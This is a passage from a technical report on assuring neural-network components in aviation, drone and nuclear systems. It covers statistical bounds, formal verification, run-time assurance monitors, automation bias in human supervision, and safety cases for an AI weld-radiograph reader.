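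A missed runway is the milder kind of failure because the display can go blank. Moss and colleagues stress that the figure also depends on the assumed mix of approaches. They suggest learning that mix from flight records and checking a sample of the simulated cases in real flights. With those two additions, a targeted search looks like the most practical way to estimate moderately low failure rates, although it still can't find failures that the simulator doesn't reproduce.

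### Why generalisation bounds are usually too loose

EASA wants a limit on a network's extra errors on new images, and statistical theory provides formulas for it. The simplest uses a test set that played no part in training. With n independent images and 95% confidence, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by at most √(3/(2n)). For 10,000 images that is 1.2 percentage points, which is precise enough for a target error rate of 5% but not for one of 0.001%. If the network makes no errors on the test set, the earlier 3/n formula gives a much lower limit of 0.03%.

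More ambitious bounds start from the network's error rate on the training images. The training program picks one network from an enormous number of possible ones, some of which would fit those images by luck, so the bound has to allow for every possible network. If there are H possible networks and N training images, the simplest version limits the gap between the error rates on training images and new images to √((ln H + 3)/(2N)).

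A small network with a million weights, each stored in 8 bits, has 256^1,000,000 possible settings, so ln H is about 5.5 million. With the 8,000 images from the 40 training runways, the bound on the gap is more than 18, or 1,800 percentage points. An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so this bound is correct but uninformative. Reducing it to one percentage point would take about 28 billion images. Researchers have found much tighter bounds, for instance by using the fact that trained networks often compress well, but even these are rarely tight enough for a safety target. All of these bounds also assume that the new images come from the same source as the old ones, which is usually in doubt.

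Looking inside the network may give better evidence on that point. Valentin and colleagues (2026) broke a runway network's internal signals into 512 recurring patterns. They labelled a pattern "content" if it responded similarly to images from four different sources, and "style" if it did not. The network's final stage relied almost entirely on content patterns, such as runway edges, and very little on style patterns, such as colour tone. This makes it less likely that the network had learned a quirk of one simulator. However, a quirk common to all four sources would still have been labelled content, and the researchers present their test as a minimum condition for assurance, not proof of reliability.

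### Test robustness

In a robustness test, the team disturbs images that the network handles correctly until the network fails. For the runway camera, the ODD determines the disturbances. If it allows up to one pixel of blur, the team might test blur from zero to two pixels in small steps, do the same for noise, brightness and haze, and then combine them. The team can then plot how errors increase with each disturbance. If errors rise steeply just beyond the limit, the ODD is too generous, because nobody can measure blur or visibility exactly in flight.

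Mechanical engineers draw stronger conclusions from this kind of test. A bracket that holds twice its working load will almost certainly hold the working load, because stress increases with load. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no such scale of stress. Neural networks are somewhere in between. Their outputs normally change gradually as an image gets worse, but they can also change abruptly, so a network that passes at 0.8 and 1.0 pixels of blur could in principle fail at 0.9.

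Random disturbances are also a weak test against an enemy, who can use an optimisation program to search for the paint pattern that causes the most errors. The drone's testers should run the same kind of search, with access to the network, then print the most effective patterns and photograph them on real vehicles. If their search finds no harmful pattern, a better search may still find one, so the team needs a proof to rule out every pattern within some limit.

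### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check a network's behaviour for every input in a given range, rather than testing a sample. The standard example is ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones. The original system stored the correct advice for each situation in a table of more than two gigabytes, too large for many aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

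One rule is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is close ahead and approaching. To check this for every distance, angle and speed in the range, a verifier uses the network's structure. Each of the network's 300 internal units is either on, passing a signal forward, or off, outputting zero. For any fixed combination of on and off units, the network is a set of linear equations, which are easy to check, but 300 units allow about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Guy Katz and colleagues, in *Reluplex* (2017), made the problem manageable by splitting a unit into its two cases only when the proof required it. Their tool proved some properties, found counterexamples to others, and ran out of time on the rest.

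Those proofs covered single pieces of advice, but a collision depends on a series of them and on how the aircraft moves in between. In 2022, Bak and Tran examined whole encounters using the early ACAS Xu networks. They found some that ended in a collision, even assuming perfect sensors, immediate compliance with the advice and an intruder that flies straight. So a network can satisfy sensible rules about each decision while the system still fails to prevent collisions. Valentin and colleagues cite this study among the work on verifying aircraft controllers.

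Verifiers have improved a lot since 2017. The best can now check image networks with millions of weights, usually for very small changes to one given image. They calculate outer limits on what each layer can produce, and split the problem into cases only where those limits are too wide. Scale is still a serious obstacle. ACAS Xu has five inputs, while a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000. Valentin and colleagues (2025) judge that formal methods often need strong assumptions and struggle with complex problems that have many inputs.

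A faster verifier would not make up for the runway camera's missing specification, because "recognise a runway" is not a mathematical statement about pixels. The team can still prove stability. For a given photograph, it may be able to prove that changing the brightness by up to 5% never moves any predicted runway corner by more than two pixels. The proof covers every such change, which testing cannot do, but it does not cover other photographs or show that the network placed the corners correctly in the first place.

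One way around this is to build a generative model, which produces an image from a few numbers such as the aircraft's position, and verify it together with the network. The proof then covers every position in a range instead of one photograph. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) is recent work in this field. Terrier similarly suggests using a simulator as the formal specification. In both cases the proof applies only to the runways that the model or simulator can produce, which may lack the skid marks, puddles and parked vehicles found on real ones.

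Verification is more useful where the inputs are few and have a clear physical meaning. Terrier describes a network that detects broken anchor lines on offshore drilling platforms. Engineers proved that it met its specification within a defined operating range and tolerated realistic disturbances in its input data. A reviewer should still check which version of the network the proof covers, because a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for 8-bit weights on a flight computer. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that this description can be wrong.

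### Can anyone quantify the failure probability?

In a 2024 joint paper, the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) wrote that nobody yet has a way to calculate how likely an AI component is to fail. They said this makes it difficult to trust such a component with a function of any integrity, and that the rest of the system may have to provide that integrity.

The regulators' statement is too strong if taken literally. The 29-crack test puts a limit on the weld reader's probability of missing a crack, and Moss and colleagues had published an estimate for a runway detector the year before. But both figures hold only if future conditions resemble those of the test, which no calculation can establish, and neither figure is close to the level a reactor protection system needs. It would have been more defensible to write that no accepted method gives a very low failure probability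 for an AI component in conditions nobody can fully describe.

Showing that software is reliable enough was difficult before AI. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard DO-178C, which gives no guidance on methods that predict software reliability from development data because they "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". The same paper notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

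Bayesian methods let engineers combine test results with other evidence, such as a careful development process. The usual objection is that engineers can get almost any answer by choosing a convenient starting belief. Conservative Bayesian inference, developed well before 2024, partly addresses this objection. The assessor states only one limited belief, and the calculation assumes the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with it.

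Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any testing, that the runway system's failure rate is no higher than 10⁻⁶ per hour. The team wants 95% confidence that it is below 10⁻⁵. In the worst case, the assessor's 90% sits exactly at 10⁻⁶ and the other 10% just above 10⁻⁵. After n hours without failure, the confidence in the claim is

0.9e^(−n/1,000,000) / (0.9e^(−n/1,000,000) + 0.1e^(−n/100,000))

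This reaches 95% confidence after about 83,000 hours, instead of 300,000. If the assessor's initial confidence is only 50%, the team needs 327,000 hours, slightly more than with no prior belief. For a target of 10⁻⁹, with an initial 90% confidence in 10⁻¹⁰, the team needs 830 million hours. So the method can save a project with a moderate target a lot of testing, but the strictest targets still require an impractical amount.

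The assessor must also justify the 90%. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that has succeeded in all n projects so far. An observer who began with no opinion should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 90% after eight successes. No one has yet used eight comparable image networks for years in aircraft or nuclear plants, so a figure of 90% would currently rest mostly on judgement.

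Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that testing cannot show that software meets the failure rates avionics requires, but asks whether it has to be that reliable, since other safeguards can stop a failure from becoming an accident. A US research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), calls for better ways to handle uncertainty in learned models, and examines in-flight monitoring as one of them. In Britain, ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes discussions with nuclear companies about two proposed uses of AI to analyse images. ONR found no fundamental reason why these uses would be incompatible with existing regulation, although it acknowledges that there may be no consensus on how to assure AI. It suggests that operators may need extra protective measures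 during commissioning and early use, until they understand the risks better.

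## Add monitors, backups and human supervision

Tests alone cannot show that the runway camera's network is reliable enough for its most demanding uses, but other parts of the landing system can catch the network's errors before they cause harm. The protection a designer can claim from these parts, including the pilot, depends on whether they still work when the network fails.

### Switch to a backup while recovery is still possible

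In the usual design, called run-time assurance, a simpler, trusted monitor watches a complex function and switches to a safe backup when the function approaches a limit. The idea comes from the Simplex architecture of 2001, in which a verified fallback takes control whenever the system nears the edge of its safe range (*GURU*, 2026). ASTM F3269, an industry standard, applies the idea to aircraft.

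Brat and Pai (2023), in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a NASA report, divide the design into parts. Suppose that a learned controller steers the drone, which must stay out of the airspace around a hospital:

1. The complex function, here the learned controller, issues steering commands.
2. Conventional software checks the inputs, for example by comparing the satellite position with the motion sensors, so that the monitor does not rely on a false position.
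3. The monitor calculates several times a second whether the drone could still turn away in time.
4. When the margin is nearly gone, the switch disconnects the controller and connects the backup.
5. The backup, a short piece of conventional control software, turns the drone away and keeps it circling.

The difficult part is timing, because an accurate alarm raised at the boundary would come too late to keep the drone from crossing it. Suppose the drone flies straight at the boundary at 20 m/s. In a 30° bank its turning radius is V²/(g tan 30°), or about 71 m, and it needs that much room to turn parallel to the boundary. Detecting the problem, switching and banking take two seconds, during which the drone covers another 40 m, and its measured position may be wrong by 10 m. The switch therefore has to act at least 121 m from the boundary. With a 10 m/s tailwind the distance grows to about 205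 m, because the wind carries the drone towards the hospital during the turn.

Brat and Pai therefore recommend that the monitor detect violations before they happen, and that engineers verify the backup from every state in which the monitor might activate it. They also want the switching to be stable. If the learned controller regained control as soon as the drone had turned away, it might steer the drone towards the hospital again, and the learned controller and the backup could alternate until the battery ran out.

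Fighter aircraft already carry such a system, with the human pilot as the complex function that nobody can fully verify. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System warns the pilot when it predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground. If the pilot does not respond, perhaps because they lost consciousness in a hard turn, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up.

A backup need not do the whole job. The runway display can go blank, and the plant can have inspectors read every radiograph in full if the weld reader's monitor raises an alarm. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) lists circling or ending the flight as backups for a single drone under ASTM F3269. But these designs replace a possibly wrong output with a reduced one, or with none, which helps only if the aircraft can do without the full output. *Towards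 Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) examines a hypothetical system that uses cameras to keep an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. It classes both lost and false steering data as catastrophic, so switching the system off protects people only if something else can steer the aircraft.

### How good the learned part still has to be

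ASTM F3269 lets designers put run-time assurance around a function that has not gone through the usual development assurance, although they should not use it to make up for poor design. Brat and Pai would instead keep every assurance obligation on the complex function, because the function and its safeguards may interact in ways nobody predicted. They would also base the rigour of the monitor's development on the worst accident it has to prevent, and never develop it less rigorously than the function it monitors.

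The practical argument for the ASTM approach is that an authority may not need to understand the controller, which nobody can do fully, if a monitor covers every way the controller can cause harm. The drone-swarm framework applies similar reasoning, with a monitor at DAL B, basic flight software at DAL C and swarm coordination at DAL D. The monitor needs separate hardware, and the extra weight and power restrict the design to drones of more than 10 kg.

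The ASTM position is reasonable for a learned controller near a fixed boundary, since the monitor can measure everything that matters. Brat and Pai are more convincing about networks that interpret images, where monitors catch only some of the errors and how many get through still depends on the quality of the network.

### Flight tests on the X-62A

The best-known flight tests of learned controllers have used the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified to try out control software. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reported in April 2024 that the programme had made 21 test flights since December 2022. In September 2023, learned controllers flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots on board could switch off the software but did not need to during the dogfights.

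This demonstration was impressive, but it is weak evidence of reliability. Even 21 flawless flights by one fixed version would rule out only failure rates above about one flight in seven, and the engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the testing.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) contains a safety analysis of a related test, in which a neural network flies an aircraft in formation with another. Run-time assurance has to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a set area. The plan allows flights only in daylight, with no opponent, in scenarios the team has prepared and tried in simulation. It also tests the safety functions with a scripted controller in place of the network. This is sensible because a script can take the aircraft to the boundary on demand, while a well-trained network might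 never go there, which would leave the protection untested.

*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a later simulation in which a neural network flew an X-62A towards another aircraft, and the run-time assurance software steered the X-62A clear.

The most detailed flight results come from Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, although a human pilot flew the aircraft in every test. Their software does not switch abruptly between the pilot and the backup. It repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began its backup manoeuvre, a level 180° turn, and finds the smallest margin, h, that would remain before the aircraft broke a limit. It then blends the two commands:

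command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how early the backup starts to act. The backup supplies 5% of the command when βh is 3, half when βh is 0.7, and all of it when no margin remains.

In September 2024, test pilots tried to break the limits at 14 test points over five flights. In one test the pilot flew towards a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then a floor of 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them. It also stayed out of forbidden airspace when the pilot repeatedly banked towards it. But the load on the aircraft exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g, because the real controls respond less simply than the modelled ones. Near the altitude limits the aircraft bobbed up and down as control passed back and forth, and the software began to intervene rather far from the floor.

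The mathematical guarantee holds for a model that treats the aircraft as a point and leaves out wind, so the flights are useful evidence that the model is good enough for these manoeuvres. They provide less evidence about learned controllers. The software can blend commands from any source, but the proof assumes that commands change smoothly with the aircraft's state, and designers would have to check this for each network.

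### Monitor a network that interprets images

The X-62A's monitor can measure altitude and position without relying on the pilot. Monitoring the runway camera is harder, because its network is there to find the aircraft's position. If another instrument always supplied an equally good position, the airline would not need the camera.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* distinguishes three kinds of monitor. An ODD monitor checks whether the aircraft is within its approved conditions. In the paper's landing experiment, the aircraft must be between about 150 m and 5.6 km from the runway, on a path of 2.2° to 3.8°, and no more than 4° to either side, with further limits on its attitude. These are ordinary rules that engineers can verify like any other software, but the monitor needs other sensors to apply them. It also cannot detect conditions that those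 sensors do not measure, such as fog or blur in the image.

An out-of-distribution detector compares each new image with the training data. The one in this experiment measures brightness, saturation, the amount of edges and entropy (how varied the pixels are). It rejects an image if any of the four values is among the most extreme in the training set. If the cutoff is the outermost 1%, for example, it also rejects between 1% and 4% of ordinary images, depending on how often the same images are extreme on more than one measure. It may catch thick fog, but a taxiway that looks like a runway can have normal values for all four. More elaborate detectors learn to recognise unusual content, but the team then has a second learned component to assure.

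The third kind, an out-of-model-scope monitor, looks for signs that the network itself is going wrong, because a network can handle an unusual image correctly and still fail on a familiar-looking one. The researchers recorded the range of certain internal signals when the network found runways correctly in the training images. In use, their monitor raises an alarm if the signals leave that range. Such monitors can also use the network's confidence estimates, but *GURU* cites earlier research showing that uncertainty estimates become less reliable when the data change, which is when the pilot most needs a warning.

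Paul and colleagues report that a small network trained on simulated morning images had a squared error of 2.3 on other morning images and 103 on night images, about 45 times as much. Another network, trained on images from all conditions, did much better at night, but its error there was still four to six times its errors in the other conditions. A clock and a table of sunset times would be enough to prevent the morning-trained network from being used at night, and would be far easier to verify than a learned detector.

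A monitor's false alarms also cause problems. Suppose the runway network makes dangerous errors on 40 of 1,000 images, and the monitor rejects 30 of those along with 60 good ones. The team should report the 30 errors caught, the 10 missed and the 60 good images lost. As with the weld reader's threshold, a stricter setting would catch more errors but raise more false alarms, and users soon stop paying attention to a display that keeps going blank.

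### Calculate the effect of shared failures

Suppose the network gives an unsafe output once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses 1% of these. If the two fail independently, undetected errors occur at a rate of

10⁻³ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ per hour

This meets the limit for a major failure condition, which is what the runway camera needs in clear daylight. Now suppose that 5% of the network's failures have a cause that also disables the monitor, such as a misaligned camera that supplies both of them. The monitor misses all of those, plus 1% of the other 95%:

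10⁻³ × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

The system now has six times the permitted rate, although the monitor still catches 94% of the errors. Making the monitor better at its ordinary work hardly helps:

| Failures that also disable the monitor | Other failures the monitor misses | Undetected errors per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5% | 1% | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5% | 0.1% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
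| 0.5% | 1% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

The team also has to justify the percentage in the first column. To show with 95% confidence that shared failures make up less than 0.5% of the total, it would need to observe about 600 network failures with the monitor working every time. At one failure per 1,000 hours, that would take 600,000 hours of flight. The team will have to provoke failures in a simulator instead, which contains only the shared causes that somebody thought of. An applicant who multiplies two failure rates can therefore expect the reviewer to ask first why the failures are independent.

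### Give the layers different weaknesses

Nuclear engineers have long designed against shared failures, and the joint paper by CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC applies their principles to AI. The weld reader example shows how these principles differ.

Redundancy means having more than one item for a job. Two copies of the weld reader protect the plant if one computer breaks, but both will miss the same crack. Diversity means using different methods. For example, ultrasonic inspection finds cracks from echoes, so it may clearly detect a crack that leaves only a faint trace on a radiograph. According to *GURU*, experience with digital control systems in nuclear plants suggests that software faults common to every identical copy are the main cause of shared failures, and diverse designs are the established defence.

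Separation keeps items apart so that one fire, power fault or intruder cannot disable them all. Defence in depth combines several independent layers of protection so that safety does not depend on any single one. For example, a nuclear plant would rely on inspection to find a crack in a pipe, on leak detection if the inspection misses it, and on emergency cooling if the pipe breaks.

The regulators also want the technology to be as simple as the task allows, so that engineers can understand how it may fail. Sometimes the plant does not need AI at all. In other cases a simple device can limit what the AI does. Suppose an AI system adjusts the speed of a pump to save energy, and conventional electronics keep the speed between 90% and 100% whatever the AI commands. If every speed in that range is safe, engineers need much less confidence in the AI, though they still have to check that rapid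 changes within the range do no harm. The regulators add that for some uses the consequences of failure may be so severe that AI would be very hard to justify.

Paul and colleagues' runway-alignment system, developed in research for the FAA, shows how difficult these principles are to apply to images. It has cameras on the nose and both wings, each with its own network and a filter that blocks unsuitable images. The flight management system announces a failure if all three results disagree for ten cycles in a row. This is a good defence against one dirty lens, but darkness affects all three cameras at once, and if the filters then block every image, the aircraft loses its steering data. If the three networks share their training data, they may also agree on the same wrong answer, and the system will not announce a failure. The researchers accept that a network can always give a wrong answer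 to a normal-looking image and that downstream equipment may have to catch the error. They present a safety argument for such a system but no flight results.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, another FAA-sponsored study, published in June 2026, is similarly cautious. It assesses run-time assurance together with contingency management, which covers what the aircraft does after something has gone wrong. It treats both as ways to reduce risk, but it does not support the view that a monitor is enough to assure safety. It still calls for new AI standards and certification processes, and for more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI.

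### Treat the supervisor as another monitor

EASA told the Asian and Pacific authorities that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, although developers often cite human supervision to answer doubts about a network. It wants the supervisor to have a clear and workable role, including training, responsibility, alerts, and a way to override the system and recover. It also suggests that authorities ask whether this role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal conditions.

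The calculation for shared failures also applies to human supervisors. The team needs to know how many errors the supervisor misses, and how often the cause of the network's error also misleads the supervisor. It also has to allow for the time the supervisor needs.

In cloud, a pilot may see the ground too late to correct an error by the runway camera. An airliner approaching at 70 m/s on a 3° path descends about 3.7 m every second. If the pilot takes five seconds to notice an error and three to decide, and the aircraft takes two more to stop descending, it loses 37 m of height. That leaves plenty of room at 300 m, but if the pilot first sees the ground at 60 m, only 23 m remain, even if the aircraft started at the right height. The calculation also shouldn't rely on average reaction times. If one pilot in twenty takes 15 seconds to notice the error, the aircraft needs 73 m in those cases,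 more than the 60 m available.

### What experiments show about human supervision

People who supervise a reliable machine tend to check it less and accept its output too readily, which psychologists call automation bias or complacency. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested volunteers who had to steer, manage fuel and supervise an automatic engine monitor in a simple flight simulation. They detected 82% of the automation's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33% when its reliability was constant. The difference disappeared when supervision was their only task, but a pilot on approach always has other tasks.

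A detection rate of 33% would reduce an error rate of 10⁻³ per hour only to 6.7 × 10⁻⁴. Designers who assume that a person will catch 99% of errors are assuming a much higher detection rate than this experiment found.

Professional pilots also make such mistakes. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator. Every pilot who received a false message about an engine fire shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed nothing wrong. Many later remembered other signs of a fire that had not been there.

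For the weld reader, the closest evidence comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast images with suggestions supposedly from an AI system. The least experienced readers graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%. The study included far more wrong suggestions than a good product would make, so it does not predict how many cracks an inspector would miss. It does show that a qualified person checking the same image is not an independent check once they have seen the machine's answer.

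Supervisors can also lose the skills they need to take over. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots still flew by hand fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display, or recognising an instrument failure. A pilot would need these mental skills to detect a false runway display.

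A more recent study suggests that this loss can happen quickly. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after doctors there began using AI to find growths. The proportion of patients in whom doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4% within months. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall. An operator of the weld reader should still have its inspectors read some radiographs without it and measure how well they do.

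### Plan the handover

When a monitor detects a problem with the network, a person often has to take over. If the runway display goes blank at 100 m, the pilot has seconds to find the aircraft's position from other instruments and decide whether to continue. The nuclear regulators want designers to decide who or what detects the need for a handover, how it takes place, and when the AI may resume control. They suggest alarms for doubtful performance and training in recognising AI failures.

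Working with a neural network will be a large change for reactor operators. The regulators note that operators can memorise the logic of conventional circuits and can usually tell when an instrument is wrong by comparing it with another. They can do neither with a neural network. Some operators may trust it completely, while others may second-guess every output and lose its benefit. An explanation on the screen helps only if it gives operators something to check against the plant.

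### When to count supervision as protection

A team can count a person as a safeguard if that person has information independent of the network, enough time even when reacting slowly, and the authority and means to intervene. The team should also have measured how often people in that role catch the error, at a realistic workload and when errors are as rare as they will be in service. For the three example systems, this leads to different answers:

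| Supervision | Count it as protection? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot uses the runway camera in clear daylight | Yes, at the measured rate | The pilot can see the runway |
| Pilot uses it in cloud without other guidance | No | The pilot has nothing to compare with the display until very late |
| Inspector reads each radiograph before seeing the marks | Yes | The first reading is independent |
| Inspector looks only at marked places | Only against false alarms | The inspector never looks for the missed crack |
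| Drone operator has video from another aircraft and time to study it | Yes, at the measured rate | A disguise that works from one angle may fail from another |
| Drone operator has a few seconds of the same video | No | The image that misled the network may mislead the operator too |

Giving a human the power to override a system does not by itself change the assurance level it needs. Paul and colleagues considered their runway-alignment system with and without a human who could override it, and assumed DAL A in both cases.

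Where the answer is no, a human supervisor may still be worth having. The drone's operator will sometimes spot an ambulance that the network has mislabelled, and military rules on human judgement over the use of force may require an operator. But the safety calculation should assume that the operator catches no errors, and the designers have to meet the target by other means.

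## Make the safety case for a nuclear application

A British nuclear operator would justify using the weld reader with a safety case, which must also show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). This legal duty requires the operator to keep reducing a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

British nuclear safety cases commonly consist of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that someone could dispute, and the argument explains why the evidence, such as a test result or document, supports it. In 2025 and 2026, ONR and several operators worked through a mock case for a system very similar to the weld reader, using three main claims: the requirements are sufficiently defined, the system meets them at the start, and it will continue to meet them.

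### A short safety case for the weld reader

The plant in the earlier example has 10,000 radiographs, of which 50 show a crack. One qualified inspector now reads each radiograph, and the plant wants to add the weld reader as a second reader. The inspector reads the radiograph in full and saves the result before the software displays its marks. The inspector may add a finding after seeing the marks, but may not delete one on the grounds that the software left that place unmarked.

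The top claim is that, for the stated types of weld, this arrangement leaves fewer cracks undetected than the present inspection does, and that the remaining risk is ALARP. Six smaller claims support it:

| Subject | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Role | A fault in the reader cannot remove a finding that the inspector would have made | Written procedure; hazard analysis; tests showing that marks stay hidden until the first reading is saved |
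| Data | The training and test radiographs represent the plant's welds, films and cracks | Origin of each radiograph; counts by weld type, thickness and crack depth; test pieces cut open to confirm the labels |
| Performance | The reader finds at least 90% of cracks deeper than 2 mm, and at least half of those that inspectors miss | Blind tests on separate cracks, run by people who did not develop the reader; false alarms counted on sound welds |
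| Failure handling | Staff notice when the reader stops working properly, and can manage without it | Daily check on radiographs with known cracks; automatic rejection of poor scans; enough inspectors to work without it |
| Competence | Inspectors know the reader's limits and can still find cracks unaided | Qualifications; training records; regular tests without the software |
| ALARP | No reasonably practicable alternative leaves less risk | Comparison with other ways of inspecting |

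The claim about the reader's role matters most, because it allows the plant to tolerate a reader that performs poorly. Software testing can't fully prove this claim, because inspectors who know that a second reading will follow may take less care over the first. The plant should therefore measure inspectors' unaided detection rate before introducing the reader and again several months later.

The usual test for 90% detection with 95% confidence is not enough to support the performance claim, because a reader could pass it by finding only the cracks the inspector already finds. The plant therefore also needs to test the reader on cracks that inspectors have missed. If the reader found only half of such cracks, it would have a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%, of finding five out of five. Finding all five would therefore support, with 95% confidence, the claim that it finds more than half. But an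 inspector who finds 90% of cracks misses only five in fifty, so the plant may need about fifty confirmed cracks to get five missed ones.

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which ONR commissioned from the British safety consultancy, describes a risk in medical imaging that also applies to the data claim. If most of the positive X-rays come from one hospital, a network may learn to recognise the hospital's name on the image instead of the disease. Weld radiographs carry printed labels too. If one workshop made most of the cracked test pieces, the developers should mask its labels and include sound welds from the same workshop.

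Adelard also advises against relying on a model's own confidence values during operation, because there is little evidence that they match the probability of a correct answer. The plant should therefore not display "97% certain" beside a mark. It can still use a fixed score as the threshold for marking a place, since the blind test measures the effect of that threshold.

### Use AMLAS for the machine-learning part

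The claims about data and performance need a more detailed argument about the model. Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method that Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, provides one. ONR's project partners studied it as an example from the car industry, but its six stages also suit the weld reader:

1. **Scope.** The team starts from the hazard analysis of the whole inspection and decides which safety requirements the model has to meet. One might be to mark any crack that could grow into a leak before the next inspection.
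2. **Requirements.** The team turns these into measurable requirements for performance and robustness, such as 90% detection of cracks deeper than 2 mm across the plant's normal range of film darkness.
3. **Data.** It specifies what makes the data relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, then collects separate sets for development, for the developers' own tests and for final verification.
4. **Learning.** Developers train the model, record their choices and test it on the second set.
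5. **Verification.** People independent of the developers test the model on the third set, which the developers have not seen.
6. **Deployment.** The team installs the model with the plant's scanners and display, and checks how the whole system behaves when an input is poor or the model is wrong.

At each stage, the team fills in a standard argument pattern with its own evidence. Together, the completed patterns form the machine-learning part of the safety case. The activities resemble those in EASA's learning assurance, but they produce an argument that a reviewer can challenge claim by claim, whereas EASA sets a list of objectives to meet.

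AMLAS does not specify how many radiographs are enough or what error rate is acceptable. The link between the third and second stages is also weak. Adelard considers it difficult, perhaps impossible, to show that the trained model will meet its requirements if the data and the algorithm meet theirs. The case therefore depends heavily on independent verification.

British nuclear practice accepts both kinds of evidence. Adelard explains that the justification for a computer-based safety system has two "legs". The first, production excellence, shows that the developers worked to a high standard throughout. The second is a set of independent confidence-building measures, in which other people assess whether the finished system is fit for purpose. Records from AMLAS would support the first leg, and a blind test could support the second. Adelard thinks that AI weakens both, because good practice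 in developing it is still unsettled and independent testers can do little except treat the model as a black box.

### Compare the reader with inspection by people

An ALARP argument has to consider the realistic alternatives. This comparison uses invented but plausible figures. An inspector finds 90% of cracks and takes three minutes per radiograph. The AI reader finds 93% of all cracks but only half of those the inspector misses, and it marks 600 sound welds. When it correctly marks a crack the inspector missed, the inspector accepts the mark four times out of five. A second inspector would also find half of the cracks the first missed.

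| Way of inspecting | Cracks missed, out of 50 | Cracks missed if the reader detects none | Inspectors' hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One inspector | 5 | 5 | 500 |
| Two inspectors, separately | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 1,000 |
| One inspector, then the reader's marks | 3 | 5 | 520 |
| Reader first; inspector reads marked radiographs and 5% of the rest | 4 | 48 | 55 |

The last arrangement misses fewer cracks than one inspector and saves nearly 90% of the work. But if a new scanner or a bad software update disabled the reader, almost every crack would go undetected until someone noticed the fault. With the reader second, the same fault would leave the plant as safe as it is now.

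That protection depends on inspectors continuing to read carefully. On the same assumptions, the advantage over one inspector disappears if the inspectors' own detection rate falls from 90% to about 83%. ONR expects dutyholders to compare risks and benefits over the system's whole life, so the safety case should include this loss of skill or attention even if it would take years to appear.

Using the second reader is not automatically ALARP, because two inspectors would find slightly more cracks. At £100 an hour, the additional 480 hours would cost £48,000 and find about half a crack more. That cost may be grossly disproportionate for a drain pipe, but it probably is not for the reactor's coolant pipework, where the operator may have to use two inspectors as well as the reader. What counts as ALARP can therefore differ between welds in the same plant.

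Adelard reaches a compatible conclusion without such figures. It suggests that AI could check an operator's decisions and raise an alert when the two disagree, leaving the final decision to the operator. It also warns that a marginal improvement on some inputs is unlikely to justify a system that adds significant new ways to fail.

### What the regulators' trials found

Operators and regulators have tried out such arguments in regulatory sandboxes, where they discuss a possible application before anyone asks for approval. ONR and the Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector* describes the first sandbox, which ended in 2023. Adelard drafted mock safety, security and environment cases for two applications, and groups of about fifteen people examined the hardest parts in workshops.

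One application would help decide which parts of a plant need inspection, a task where human inspectors had about a 90% chance of detecting a defect. The AI might advise the inspectors, or it might be authorised to cancel inspections it classified as unnecessary. The other application would control or supervise robot arms in a glove box for highly radioactive material.

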